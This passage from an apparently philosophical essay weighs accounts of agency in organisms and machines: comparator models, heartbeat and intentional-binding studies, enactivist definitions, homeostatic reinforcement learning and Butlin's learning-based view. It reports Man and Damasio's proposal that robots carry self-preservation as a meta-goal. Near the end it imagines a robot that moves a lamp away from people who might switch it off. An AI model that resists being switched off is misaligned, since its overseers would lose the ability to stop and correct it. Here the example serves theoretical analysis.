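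However, Haggard sees two difficulties with the comparator model as an explanation of a feeling. First, the comparator's output is zero exactly when the person is in control. Scientists generally assume that a conscious experience goes with some signal in the brain, so it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. Second, people enjoy the results of their actions. Someone who bakes a soufflé wants to taste it, and would be disappointed if her brain cancelled the taste because she had predicted it. Seth and colleagues' version helps a little because it requires a match between predictions and *informative* signals, so a body that sent no signals at all would not count as perfectly predicted. But this doesn't explain why a match should feel like anything.

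The other difficulty is that people sometimes work out afterwards that they did something. *Synthetic agency* (Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi, 2019) gives the example of a boy who misses a target with a toy gun but sees it fall anyway. If other children were shooting, he will doubt that he knocked it down. If he was alone, he will conclude that he did. The comparison in his motor system is the same in both cases, and only his knowledge of the situation differs. Some theorists therefore separate a *feeling* of agency, which comes mainly from signals about movement, from a *judgement* of agency, which also draws on beliefs and social cues.

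Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, doubt that the brain needs a separate prediction. They favour ideomotor theory, which holds that infants first make movements by accident and learn which sensations follow them. Later, a person calls up the sensation she wants, such as the feel of a cup in her hand, and this sets off the movement that usually produces it. She feels in control if the sensation she gets matches the one she wanted. This makes the mechanism look even more like ordinary feedback, since the feedback cart also compares its measured speed with a target speed.

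### Measuring the feeling with a clock

Many researchers measure the sense of agency indirectly, through intentional binding, because asking people whether they caused something sounds odd when nobody else could have. People's answers are also biased. According to *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* (2025), they misattribute agency most when the outcome is good.

Participants watch the hand of a clock go round, press a key, and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials they report where the hand was when they pressed the key, and in others where it was when they heard the tone. The researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which participants press the key and no tone follows, or hear a tone without pressing the key. When the press causes the tone, people tend to place the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier.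 If someone places the press 30 milliseconds later than in the comparison trials and the tone 70 milliseconds earlier, the perceived interval has shrunk by 100 milliseconds. Haggard reports that this compression disappeared when participants' movements were passive rather than voluntary, which is the main reason for connecting it with agency.

But binding is only loosely connected to the experience of acting. Haggard cites an analysis of many experiments in which people also showed binding, though less of it, when they watched someone else act, so some of the effect must come from something else. The size of the effect also depends on both prediction and hindsight. In an experiment by Haggard and James Moore, a key press sometimes produced a tone. When a tone was likely, people judged the press to have happened later even on trials without one, so they must have been anticipating it. When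 a tone was less likely, they did so only if they heard one, so the tone had changed their perception of an action that was already over.

Legaspi and colleagues describe a mathematical model that treats the sense of agency as confidence that an action caused an outcome. This confidence is high if the signals are reliable and fit a strong prior belief that such actions cause such outcomes. The model yields a judgement of agency if this confidence exceeds the confidence that the action and outcome were unrelated. It reproduced the results of the intentional binding experiment, although nobody supposes that it feels anything. Finding intentional binding in a robot would therefore be poor evidence that the robot felt in control.

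### Adding the heart

The comparator model concerns movements and their effects. Seth and colleagues added predictions about the body's internal condition to explain *presence*, the sense that oneself and the world are real. People with depersonalisation disorder lose some of this sense. They often describe the world as unreal or distant, as if looking at it through a window, but they don't normally have delusions or hallucinations.

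The model has an agency component and a presence component. Each issues control signals, predicts their results and compares the predictions with the actual results. When someone runs upstairs, the agency component sends commands to her legs and predicts what the steps will feel like. The presence component sends signals that regulate her heart and other organs, and predicts the internal sensations that will follow. If it predicts 120 heartbeats a minute and her heart is beating at that rate, the match contributes to her sense of being really there. Seth and colleagues propose that this sense weakens when the predictions are imprecise. They think the comparison takes place in the anterior insular cortex, a brain region that is less active than usual in people with depersonalisation disorder.

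Other researchers have proposed that such signals anchor the difference between self and other. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* describes one's own body as special among physical objects because it produces a constant "background buzz" of sensation. According to *Bodily Self-Disturbances and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* (2025), the steadiness of internal signals anchors people's experience of their physical selves. People can close their eyes or leave a noisy room, but their heartbeat is always with them. Evidence for the proposal comes from the rubber hand illusion, in which a visible rubber hand begins to feel like part of a participant's body when an experimenter strokes it in time with the participant's hidden real hand. *The influence of cardiac synchronisation on self-attribution to external objects* (2024) cites a finding that people who perceive their own heartbeats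 accurately are less prone to the illusion. However, the illusion concerns body ownership rather than agency, since people can feel that a hand is theirs without doing anything with it.

In Seth and colleagues' model, neither presence nor the sense of agency is necessary or sufficient for the other. They don't claim that people need predictions about their hearts to feel in control. They point out that disorders of presence and agency don't always occur together, and that experimenters can change how much control people feel without changing their heart rate. They also class the sense of limb position as exteroception, which means perception of the outer world and of the body's position in it. In their terms, therefore, even the agency component relies mainly on exteroceptive signals.

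The two components do interact. Seth and colleagues put agency at a higher level than presence, so that the agency component also predicts how a movement will alter the body's internal state. *Presence Is Reality* (2026) describes a rival model that reverses this relationship, in which the function of presence is to generate agency. The rival model would fit much better with the view that agency depends on the inner body, but it needs evidence that internal signals affect the sense of agency.

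### The heartbeat experiments

Koreki, Goeta and colleagues (2022) looked for such evidence in *The relationship between interoception and agency and its modulation by heartbeats*. They recruited 33 people and analysed the results of 26, after excluding three with chronic illnesses, two whose heart recordings had failed and two with extreme scores.

The participants first counted their heartbeats over periods of 25 to 50 seconds without touching any part of their bodies. They then did a discrimination task. In each of its 20 trials, they heard ten tones that either coincided with their heartbeats or came 300 milliseconds later, and they judged whether the tones were in time with their heartbeats. Finally, they did the clock task, with 40 trials in each condition, while electrodes recorded their heartbeats.

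On average, the perceived interval between press and tone shrank by 106 milliseconds. It shrank more in people who did better on the discrimination task. The correlation was 0.46, so discrimination statistically accounted for about a fifth of the variation in binding (r² = 0.21). The relationship remained after Koreki and colleagues allowed for age, sex, education, heart rate and several other factors. People who were better at counting their heartbeats did not show more binding. Koreki and colleagues had expected the two heartbeat tasks to differ in this way, because the discrimination task requires people to connect an internal signal with an external one, as the clock task may also do. They could also rule out that some participants were just better at both the discrimination and clock tasks, since strong binding means less accurate judgements of time.

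They also compared two phases of the heartbeat. During systole, when the heart pumps out blood, pressure sensors in the arteries signal the beat to the brain. During diastole, between beats, these signals are weaker. Across the whole group, binding was 99 milliseconds at systole and 108 at diastole, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the better people were at discrimination, the more their binding at systole tended to exceed their binding at diastole.

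Koreki and colleagues call the study exploratory, and there are good reasons to treat it that way. Their main statistical model had nine explanatory variables for only 26 people. The result about the phases of the heartbeat was barely significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.047), and it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.066) when they put the two people with extreme scores back into the same model. The average score for discrimination was 0.58, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 20 trials, a person who guesses every time gets 12 or more right about a quarter of the time, so some of the apparent differences in ability were probably luck. Everyone did the heartbeat tasks before the clock task, which may have affected the results. We also can't tell from a correlation whether sensing one's heart strengthens the sense of agency, the sense of agency strengthens the ability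 to sense one's heart, or neither affects the other.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Altered sense of agency in schizophrenia* (Koreki, Terasawa and colleagues, 2024), used the clock task with 42 patients with schizophrenia and a comparison group of 29 other people. Binding was about 18 milliseconds stronger at systole than at diastole in the comparison group, but about 3 milliseconds weaker in the patients. The difference between the groups was only just significant, but it became clearer when the researchers divided each person's figure by that person's total binding. The comparison group's result agrees with an earlier experiment by Herman and Tsakiris, but not with the 2022 study, which found no overall difference between the phases. The 2024 experiment measured when participants' hearts were beating but not how well they could perceive the beats, so it provides no second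 estimate of the correlation of 0.46.

Reviews have treated the evidence cautiously. *How does the developing mind construct a self?* (2026) cites the 2022 correlation as a sign that sensitivity to internal signals may be related to the sense of agency. *The Mind From Within* (2026) calls the relationship positive, if indirect, and adds that the phase of the heartbeat doesn't seem to affect people's explicit reports of control. The experiments may therefore have found an influence on the perception of time more than on the feeling of control. Even a secure result would only concern how strongly people feel their agency, since those who do badly on heartbeat tasks press the key as deliberately as anyone else.

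### When the feeling and the fact disagree

If people can act without feeling that they act, then the feeling cannot be what makes something an action. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome are a doubtful example, because they may be right that the hand's movements are not their actions. People who act under orders are a better one. Haggard cites an experiment in which coercion reduced intentional binding, which suggests that the participants felt less in control, but they still intentionally did what they were told. Conversely, some people with psychosis feel that they control events they have no influence over, and the feeling doesn't turn those events into actions.

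The best reply is that an agent must have a general ability to sense its own agency, but need not sense it correctly every time. Similarly, a person who sometimes misjudges a distance can still see. Adlam and colleagues' conditions for agency also concern what an agent is able to do. The reply deals well with illusions and coercion, and can also accommodate newborn babies, whose jerky movements hardly seem aimed at anything. Haggard thinks that children learn the sense of agency slowly, along with the capacity for voluntary action, which is roughly what we would expect if the view were right.

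But two abilities can develop together without one depending on the other, and on some accounts a system must already be an agent to develop a sense of agency. Liesner and Kunde define agents as systems that take in sensory data and produce outputs that change those data. They think only such systems can develop a sense of agency. A defender of the bodily view can reject this definition, which is about as broad as Russell and Norvig's and would include the feedback cart.

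It is also unclear what the ability is. If it is the ability to distinguish one's own effects from other events, the cart has it once engineers have added the labels. A defender who means the ability to *feel* the difference has to explain why acting requires the feeling as well as the distinction. Learning from one's actions seems to require only the distinction. Responsibility doesn't seem to require the feeling either, although Haggard notes that legal systems often assume that people experience agency over the effects they predict. A court can find someone guilty who sincerely feels that she was not in control, because its verdict is about what she did and her experience is only part of the evidence.

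### Whether the feedback has to come from the body

Liesner and Kunde also question the bodily part of the view, arguing that feedback from the body has no special role in the sense of agency. They call this feedback "interoception", but they use the word for touch and the sense of limb position rather than for heartbeat or temperature. Someone who moves a cursor with a mouse can aim for the feeling of her hand moving or for a path of the cursor on the screen. Either way, she feels in control if she gets what she aimed for. Bodily feedback has an advantage only because people have had more practice with it, starting before birth.

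They do think such feedback has a special role in body ownership, the sense that a body is one's own. If control were enough for ownership, everything in view would belong to your body, because the whole scene shifts on your retina whenever you move your eyes. Your body is different because it produces signals no other object can give you. You can see a ball touch a table or touch your hand, but you feel it only when it touches your hand. In an experiment by Liesner and colleagues, participants moved a cursor with a hand they could not see. The cursor sometimes moved in the same direction as the hand and sometimes in the opposite direction. It was equally predictable in both cases, but only the cursor that moved with the hand came to feel like part of the body.

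There are two good replies to Liesner and Kunde's argument. First, it concerns touch and limb position, and they acknowledge that signals from the heart and other organs also matter to the development of a self. It therefore doesn't directly count against an account based on the heart, although much the same argument would apply if heartbeats were only one more source of feedback. Second, their evidence suggests that the body has some special influence on the sense of agency. People feel less in control when what they see conflicts with what their hand feels, even if they control the result equally well. A conflict between two external effects, such as a sight and a sound, doesn't weaken the feeling in the same way. Liesner and Kunde think the feeling weakens because the conflicting signals call up different movements that the person has learned to associate with them.

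But something can influence the feeling of agency without being necessary for acting. The person with the reversed cursor is still controlling it, even if it feels strange. People who have lost most of their sense of touch and limb position are a more serious problem for the view. Some of them describe their bodies as tools for affecting the world, and they must continuously work to replace the missing signals with vision. Liesner and Kunde report that reversed visual feedback, which makes most people perform much worse, doesn't consistently do so in these patients, and suspect that it doesn't reduce their sense of agency either. If someone can act, and feel that she acts, by watching her hands, then the feedback doesn't have to come from touch or limb position. Signals from the heart might still be necessary, since these patients have lost a different kind of sensation.

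Liesner and Kunde expect an artificial self to need some sort of private signals, which only the machine's own body can generate. Roboticists have already used joint readings in place of the sense of limb position, and pressure sensors in an artificial skin in place of touch. The cart's wheel sensor is a simple example, because it measures only the turning of the cart's own wheels.

### Building a sense of control

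Some robots already contain comparators. A robot's motors make noise, which can drown out the voices it is supposed to record. Legaspi and colleagues describe robots that learn to predict this noise from their own movements, so that their programs can reduce it. The prediction improves the robot's performance whether or not the robot feels that the noise is its own.

Legaspi and colleagues consider a comparator insufficient for a full sense of agency. They propose adding methods that AI researchers developed for other purposes. One is causal inference, which would let a system work out what would have happened if it had not acted, as the boy with the toy gun does. Another is a measure of how fluently, or easily, the system selects an action, because people feel more in control when a choice comes easily. They suggest calculating this from the probabilities of the available actions. If a program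 gives two actions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, its uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if both probabilities are 0.5, so the first selection is more fluent.

They expect the main benefit to be in cooperation with people. A system that models both its own control and the user's could take over less of a task when the user starts to feel she has lost control, but they did not test such a system. They also write of giving AI a subjective recognition of its own agency, but every part of their proposal is a calculation, and they give no argument that combining these calculations would produce an experience.

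In *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021) went further and built a sense of control into a simulated agent. The agent can only steer a spaceship left or right as the ship descends at a fixed speed between walls and obstacles. In some places the ship drifts. Coloured borders mark some of the drifts, while others are hidden or random. The agent has two layers. The upper layer selects a goal, such as the gap to the left of an obstacle, and the lower layer makes quick corrections to keep the ship moving towards it.

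Each layer keeps a number for how well it is in control. The lower layer updates its number *s* by the rule

*s* ← *s* + *K*(*p* − *s*)

where *p* is a score for how closely the ship's latest movement matched the intended one, and *K* determines how quickly *s* follows the score. The upper layer's number follows *s* more slowly. Every 50 milliseconds it rises by 0.1 if *s* is higher, or falls by 0.1 if *s* is more than 0.1 lower. When the upper number drops below a threshold, the agent selects a new goal.

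Suppose both numbers are 0.8 when the ship enters a drift that reduces *p* to 0.2. If *K* is 0.5 and we assume for simplicity that the lower number also changes every 50 milliseconds, it falls to 0.5, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.24. The upper number falls to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent changes its goal after 200 milliseconds. A single gust would not make it change its goal, because the lower number would recover before the upper one had fallen far.

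Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, testing ten versions of the agent in six situations. Both numbers were usually lower before a change of strategy than after it. A higher threshold led to more changes of strategy but not to fewer crashes, and Kahl and colleagues concluded that changing strategy does not in itself reduce crashes. The versions that gave equal weight to the two layers crashed least.

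The simulations therefore provide little evidence that the sense of control improved the agent's performance. A rise in the numbers after a change of strategy is weak evidence of improvement, because *p* measures how well the ship follows its current goal, and an easier goal can raise *p* without making the ship safer. The comparison version lacked the whole upper layer, not just its sense of control, so any advantage of the full agent might have come from its ability to select goals. A better test would keep both layers but change strategy at random moments or fixed intervals, regardless of the numbers. Each version was simulated only once in each situation, so luck may also have affected the results.

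Kahl and colleagues suggest that a robot could still use the signal by switching to a safer mode or asking a person for help when its sense of control is low, much as the self-monitoring cart does when its predictions for the ramp keep failing. But this self-monitoring is still adaptive control in the wide sense. Kahl and colleagues say that their model is not an account of subjective experience as such. Their "sense of control" is a number that affects which goal the agent selects, and it would affect the selection in the same way if the agent felt nothing.

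## The view that an agent must have needs of its own

Some philosophers and scientists think that only systems with something to lose can act. A bacterium that never finds food falls apart, but the program that steers the simulated spaceship loses nothing when the ship crashes. Likewise, a late delivery is a problem for the people at the packing station but not for the warehouse cart. Proponents argue that a controller pursues its designer's goal, while an organism has goals because it must keep itself going. Researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask "whose goals?" in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019).

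Something can be an agent even if someone else set its goal. A courier takes parcels to addresses that other people chose, and she is still acting. But she took the job for reasons of her own, such as paying her rent. On this view, an agent can act on goals set by others only if it does so for the sake of its own goals, which come from its needs.

### An individual, an asymmetry and a norm

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this idea into a definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They are enactivists, who explain minds by how organisms maintain themselves by actively interacting with their surroundings. They start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment, and derive three conditions from it, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

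Individuality means that the system itself draws the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A table, lamp and computer form a unit, a workplace, only because someone uses them together. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a robot is a unit in a similarly weak sense, because its parts are mechanically connected and its designer judges the whole by its performance. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build and repair the membrane around them.

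Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and not just something that outside forces push around. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it interact with gravity and the air in almost the same way. They settle on a weaker idea, which they express in three equations:

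d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since each state changes in response to both. But the agent can sometimes change *p*, which is part of *Q*. For example, when a diver pushes off with her legs, she replaces the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a condition or a state, and they would like a more principled test.

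Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, but a cell can fail to recover its stability after a disturbance. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases:

| | Individual | Source of the activity | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
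| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies only to a particular exchange with the environment, so the person with tremors can still be an agent in everything else she does. The table therefore mixes Wong's two problems, because it includes both a system that is not an agent (the gas) and a movement that is not an action (the tremor).

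Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down on its own. They call such a network precarious, because it lasts only as long as its own activity keeps it going. To be an agent, the network must also change its exchange with the environment in ways that help to maintain it. This last requirement excludes a candle flame. The flame's heat melts the wax that feeds it, but the flame does nothing to get more when the wax runs low.

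The definition does not mention prediction or a world model. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that from the bacterium's perspective, its surroundings are only a rising and falling chemical intensity, with no indication that it is moving through space. The bacterium therefore fails Adlam and colleagues' requirement that an agent represent its own place in the world. The two accounts disagree about the simplest agents as well as about machines.

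### A cart that recharges itself

The self-monitoring cart comes close to meeting the definition. It can drive only if its battery has charge, and the battery gains charge only if the cart drives to the charger, so neither process would last without the other. When the charge falls to 20 percent, the cart changes what it is doing, which keeps both processes going.

Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude the cart by appealing to a requirement they describe as implicit in their definition, that regulation must come from the system as a whole. A component that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system acts on that system like an outside constraint, and the cart's recharging rule is such a component. But some animal reflexes also seem to work independently of the rest of the body, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open.

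Driving and charging are better described as things the cart does than as what it consists of. They keep the cart running, but it still has its frame, wheels and program when the battery is flat, and it will work again if someone plugs it in a year later. A bacterium depends on its activity to stay in existence. When it starves to death, its parts break down, and food no longer helps.

### Machines that can sense danger to themselves

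Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a "meta-goal", as living organisms do. They look to soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, for the bodies of such machines. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose building robots that can sense threats to their own existence and would then have to develop feelings to guide their efforts to survive. These feelings would concern the state of the robot's body, perhaps along with whether it is in control of its movements.

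To have a need, a machine must detect danger to its body and do something about it. A body that can tear is not enough, since a wine glass is also fragile. But the machine could detect and respond to danger without feeling anything, as the cart does when its battery is low, so the step from self-preservation to feeling needs a separate argument. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition does not depend on that step, since they count the bacterium as an agent without claiming that it feels hungry.

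### Reward as the reduction of a drive

For a machine to act on its needs, its program has to work out which actions are worth taking given those needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that most theories of reinforcement learning don't explain where the body's basic rewards come from. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) calculates these rewards from the state of the body. It defines a drive, which measures how far internal variables such as temperature and glucose are from their set points. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

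Take a single variable, energy, with a set point of 100, and let

drive = (100 − energy)²/100

At an energy of 60, the drive is 16. A meal of 20 units raises energy to 80 and lowers the drive to 4, so the meal is worth 12. At an energy of 90, the drive is 1. The same meal raises energy to 110, where the drive is also 1, so the meal is worth 0. At 95 it would be worth −2, because the animal would end up further above the set point than it had been below it. Here the food's loss of value follows from what the animal has eaten, whereas in the earlier example of the lever and the chain the food simply became worthless.

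Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising these rewards also keeps the internal variables as close as possible to their set points over time, provided that the learner discounts later rewards. If *D*₀, *D*₁ and so on are the drives at successive moments and γ is the discount factor, the total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Collecting the terms for each drive gives

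*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The learner cannot change *D*₀, so if γ is less than 1, it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of the later drives.

Without discounting, the drives between the first and last moments cancel out. Suppose an animal's energy starts and ends at 60. If it rises to 80 in between, the rewards are 12 and −12. If it falls to 40 in between, they are −20 and 20. Both pairs add up to zero, although the second involves getting much hungrier. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 1.2 and −2, so the learner avoids the hunger. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that animals will take an outcome that brings them closer to the set point before one that takes them further away.

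Keramati and Gutkin's theory also explains how animals can respond to a need before it arises. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave animals a distinctive signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to counteract the cooling in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learners acquired the same response, because it reduced their total deviation from the set point.

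In another simulation, a learner could raise or lower an internal variable by one unit at each step. The set point was 0, and the learner started at 30 with no information about which direction was better. In a million steps it never went beyond 40. It moved at random at first, but long runs in one direction are rare, and the chance of ten upward steps in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Each step away from the set point also brought a negative reward, which made the next such step less likely. Among 100,000 learners that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61. Keramati and Gutkin take this to show how animals could learn to avoid extreme states without ever experiencing them. But the simulation had no fatal states, and if a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one learner would have died. The result therefore depends on the fatal limits being far enough away.

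An animal's drives can also fail to match its needs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from taste and smell, which would also explain why animals seek out saccharin although it contains no calories. On this account, animals pursue what they estimate will meet their needs, even when the estimate is wrong.

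### Internal states in artificial agents

*Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general framework for giving artificial agents internal states. It draws on Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, who defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within bounds and deliberately ignored what the system was made of. In this framework, engineers separate the rules for how internal states change from the rules for external states, allow only selected influences between the two, and calculate the basic reward from the internal states.

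The engineers would write one rule for the cart's charge and another for its position. The warehouse could affect the charge only in certain ways, such as through the charger or the weight of a load. The program would earn reward for keeping the charge within its range, and deliveries would earn reward only if they helped with that. Lee and colleagues do not require internal states to be inside a physical body, and they suggest applying their framework to areas such as manufacturing and financial modelling. An enactivist would say this leaves out the main point, because a financial model does not fall apart when one of its variables leaves its range.

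Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes variables that regulate behaviour from mere telemetry. If the cart's battery gauge only sends the charge to a screen, it is telemetry. To count as interoceptive, the reading must help to determine what the cart does, as part of a larger system that regulates the cart over both short and long periods. Candia-Rivera also lists four requirements that researchers could measure. An interoceptive agent must:

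- keep estimates of its own operating state, such as its energy or workload;
- hold these variables within bounds despite disturbances;
- track its uncertainty accurately, and adjust its learning, exploration or decisions accordingly;
- change its subgoals when its internal state deviates, and not rely only on rewards from outside.

The self-monitoring cart already estimates its charge and normally keeps its battery from running out, interrupting deliveries when necessary. It has no accurate measure of its uncertainty, but engineers could add one. The requirements are therefore fairly easy to meet. This is no objection to Candia-Rivera, who offers them as research tools and denies that such machines have any existential concern. But meeting them would not satisfy someone who thinks an agent needs a real stake in what happens.

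One of Candia-Rivera's formulas shows how weak an artificial need can be. The program's reward is its task reward minus λ times a penalty for internal deviations, where λ sets how much those deviations matter. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 2 and the penalty for a nearly flat battery is 4, a delivery worth 5 yields −3, but a delivery worth 10 yields 2. A large enough task reward would therefore lead the program to run the battery flat. To prevent this, the program needs a limit that no task reward can override, and Candia-Rivera's full design includes one. He also proposes testing versions of the design with one or two parts removed, to find out whether the parts work better together than separately.

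### Who chose the set point

Engineers choose the set points in all these designs. Someone decided that the cart should recharge at 20 percent, just as someone decided that it should deliver loads, so it is unclear why we should call the need for charge the cart's own.

Agency can't require choosing one's own set points, because nobody chose to have a body temperature of about 36.5°C. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixes both the set points and the shape of the drive. Whether a designer was involved doesn't seem to matter either. Suppose that biologists alter a bacterium so that it thrives at 45°C and dies at 37°C. The biologists chose the temperature, but the need for warmth is still the bacterium's. The slogan that a controller's goal belongs to its designer is therefore wrong about what distinguishes controllers from organisms with needs of their own.

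Enactivists can reply that it matters why the norm holds. If an engineer changes the cart's threshold from 20 percent to 5, then 5 percent becomes the right time to recharge, because the norm was just a number that someone stored. No such change could make a body temperature of 50°C safe for a person. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an organism's norms come from the conditions its own organisation needs to survive.

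This is a good reply about numbers in software, but machines also have physical limits. A motor that gets too hot burns out because of how it works, whatever threshold its engineers have stored. The remaining difference is that the motor, unlike a cell, doesn't make or repair its own parts. The enactivist's case therefore depends on precarious self-production, since neither vulnerability nor a drive is enough. A program that calculates its reward from a drive still uses feedback to approach a set point, so anyone who dismisses the executive loop as only control would have to dismiss this program too.

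Self-production may not be enough to create norms either. A cell needs food to continue, but a fire also needs oxygen, and nobody thinks a fire ought to get it. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that enactivists have defined value and normativity ambiguously. What would keep a system going is not the same as what the system itself treats as better or worse. Barandiaran and colleagues try to connect the two by requiring the system to regulate itself by its norms, but they say they still need to explain how it can be sensitive to norms that emerge from all its parts together.

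### Whether artificial agency is impossible or only difficult

Enactivists disagree about what their view implies for machines. Candia-Rivera distinguishes a strong position, which ties autonomy to an organism's production of itself through metabolism, from a "soft" one, which allows artificial forms of self-maintenance. On the strong position, a machine assembled from finished parts can't be an agent if its parts don't produce one another. The strong position still allows for artificial agents, because chemists might make one. Barandiaran and colleagues mention work on protocells, which are simple cell-like systems made in the laboratory.

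Barandiaran and colleagues take the softer position and consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes in a self-maintaining network need not be chemical. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, uses the same idea to support an account that runs from protocells to human autonomy, in which goals play the role that equilibria play in physics.

For robots, they suggest networks of habits. Suppose a robot's habit of circling a lamp gains 2 units of strength each time the robot performs it, loses 1 unit every hour, and disappears for good at zero. The habit then lasts only if the robot keeps performing it. If the robot also learned to move the lamp away from people who might switch it off, its behaviour would help preserve the organisation that produced it. Engineers would still have written the rule for gaining and losing strength, but they would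 not have chosen the habit.

This is far more than current machines do, but it makes artificial agency difficult rather than impossible. It also helps the view deal with people who act against their bodily needs, such as someone on hunger strike, who is clearly acting although she is harming her body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that come from psychological or cultural forms of life, so they could say that she is maintaining a commitment that is part of who she is. On this reading, however, "need" covers much more than survival.

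They still hold that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learners. It would also exclude Lee and colleagues' version of the cart, because its engineers decided that charge should be the source of reward.

### Goals that come from learning

Butlin explains goals without appealing to needs. He sets aside Barandiaran and colleagues' definition because it focuses on biology, and starts from the idea that a thing's history can give it standards of success. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners reproduce. Pumping blood is therefore a heart's function, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Learning resembles natural selection in that it preserves some features of a system because of their effects.

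Something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in limiting functions to those that arise from certain processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. These processes can build complicated adaptations and reliably produce the same result in varied conditions.

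A system can have a function without having a goal. A heart and AlexNet both have functions, but neither pursues anything. Butlin thinks a system gets goals only from the kind of learning he requires for agency, which is sensitive to instrumental value. When a system learns this way, we can explain some of its outputs by what they contribute to reward over an episode. The goal belongs to the whole system rather than to one of its parts, because the whole system interacts with its environment throughout the episode.

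Butlin would therefore answer "whose goals?" differently, attributing the goal to the learner because learning to get the reward shaped its behaviour. The engineers chose the reward, but nobody programmed the learner at the junction to turn right. The account doesn't imply that failure would be bad for the learner.

The weak point in this account is that it requires learning. Butlin reports that Daniel Dennett asked why the connection between circumstances and behaviour had to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would be agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying because it gives no objection to the result except that it is unappealing. He adds that agents may need autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, but he largely grants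 the learning requirement to discuss other matters.

The two accounts lead to nearly opposite conclusions about simple cases. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium that swims towards food by an inherited mechanism, without learning, as a clear example of an agent, whereas Butlin does not count it as one. He does count a program that learns to play Atari games, which they exclude. Calculating a program's reward from its battery level would not change either conclusion. Butlin would count the program as an agent if it learned in the right way, whatever its reward was based on. An enactivist would count it only if its behaviour helped to maintain the organisation that made it what it was.

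Butlin's account fits better with what we ordinarily say about actions. A woman who no longer needed food, warmth or repair, and whose body would last forever whatever she did, could still play chess. She would be acting when she moved a bishop to protect her king, and she could still fail to win. An enactivist can answer that she still has interests and commitments that need upkeep, even though her body doesn't. But if an interest in chess can serve as a need, the enactivist has to explain why a goal that a machine has learned to pursue could not.

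## The view that agency comes in kinds and degrees

Enactivists and Butlin may disagree about bacteria and Atari programs because they are describing different kinds of agency. On this view, the question of whether a machine is an agent or a controller has no single answer, because a controller can also be an agent of some simple kind, or to some small degree.

### Tomasello's tiers

Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, describes kinds of agency that evolved one on top of another. He starts from a control system, and gives thermostats and self-driving cars as examples, since both pursue reference values while circumstances change. He then adds tiers, each of which monitors and controls the tier below:

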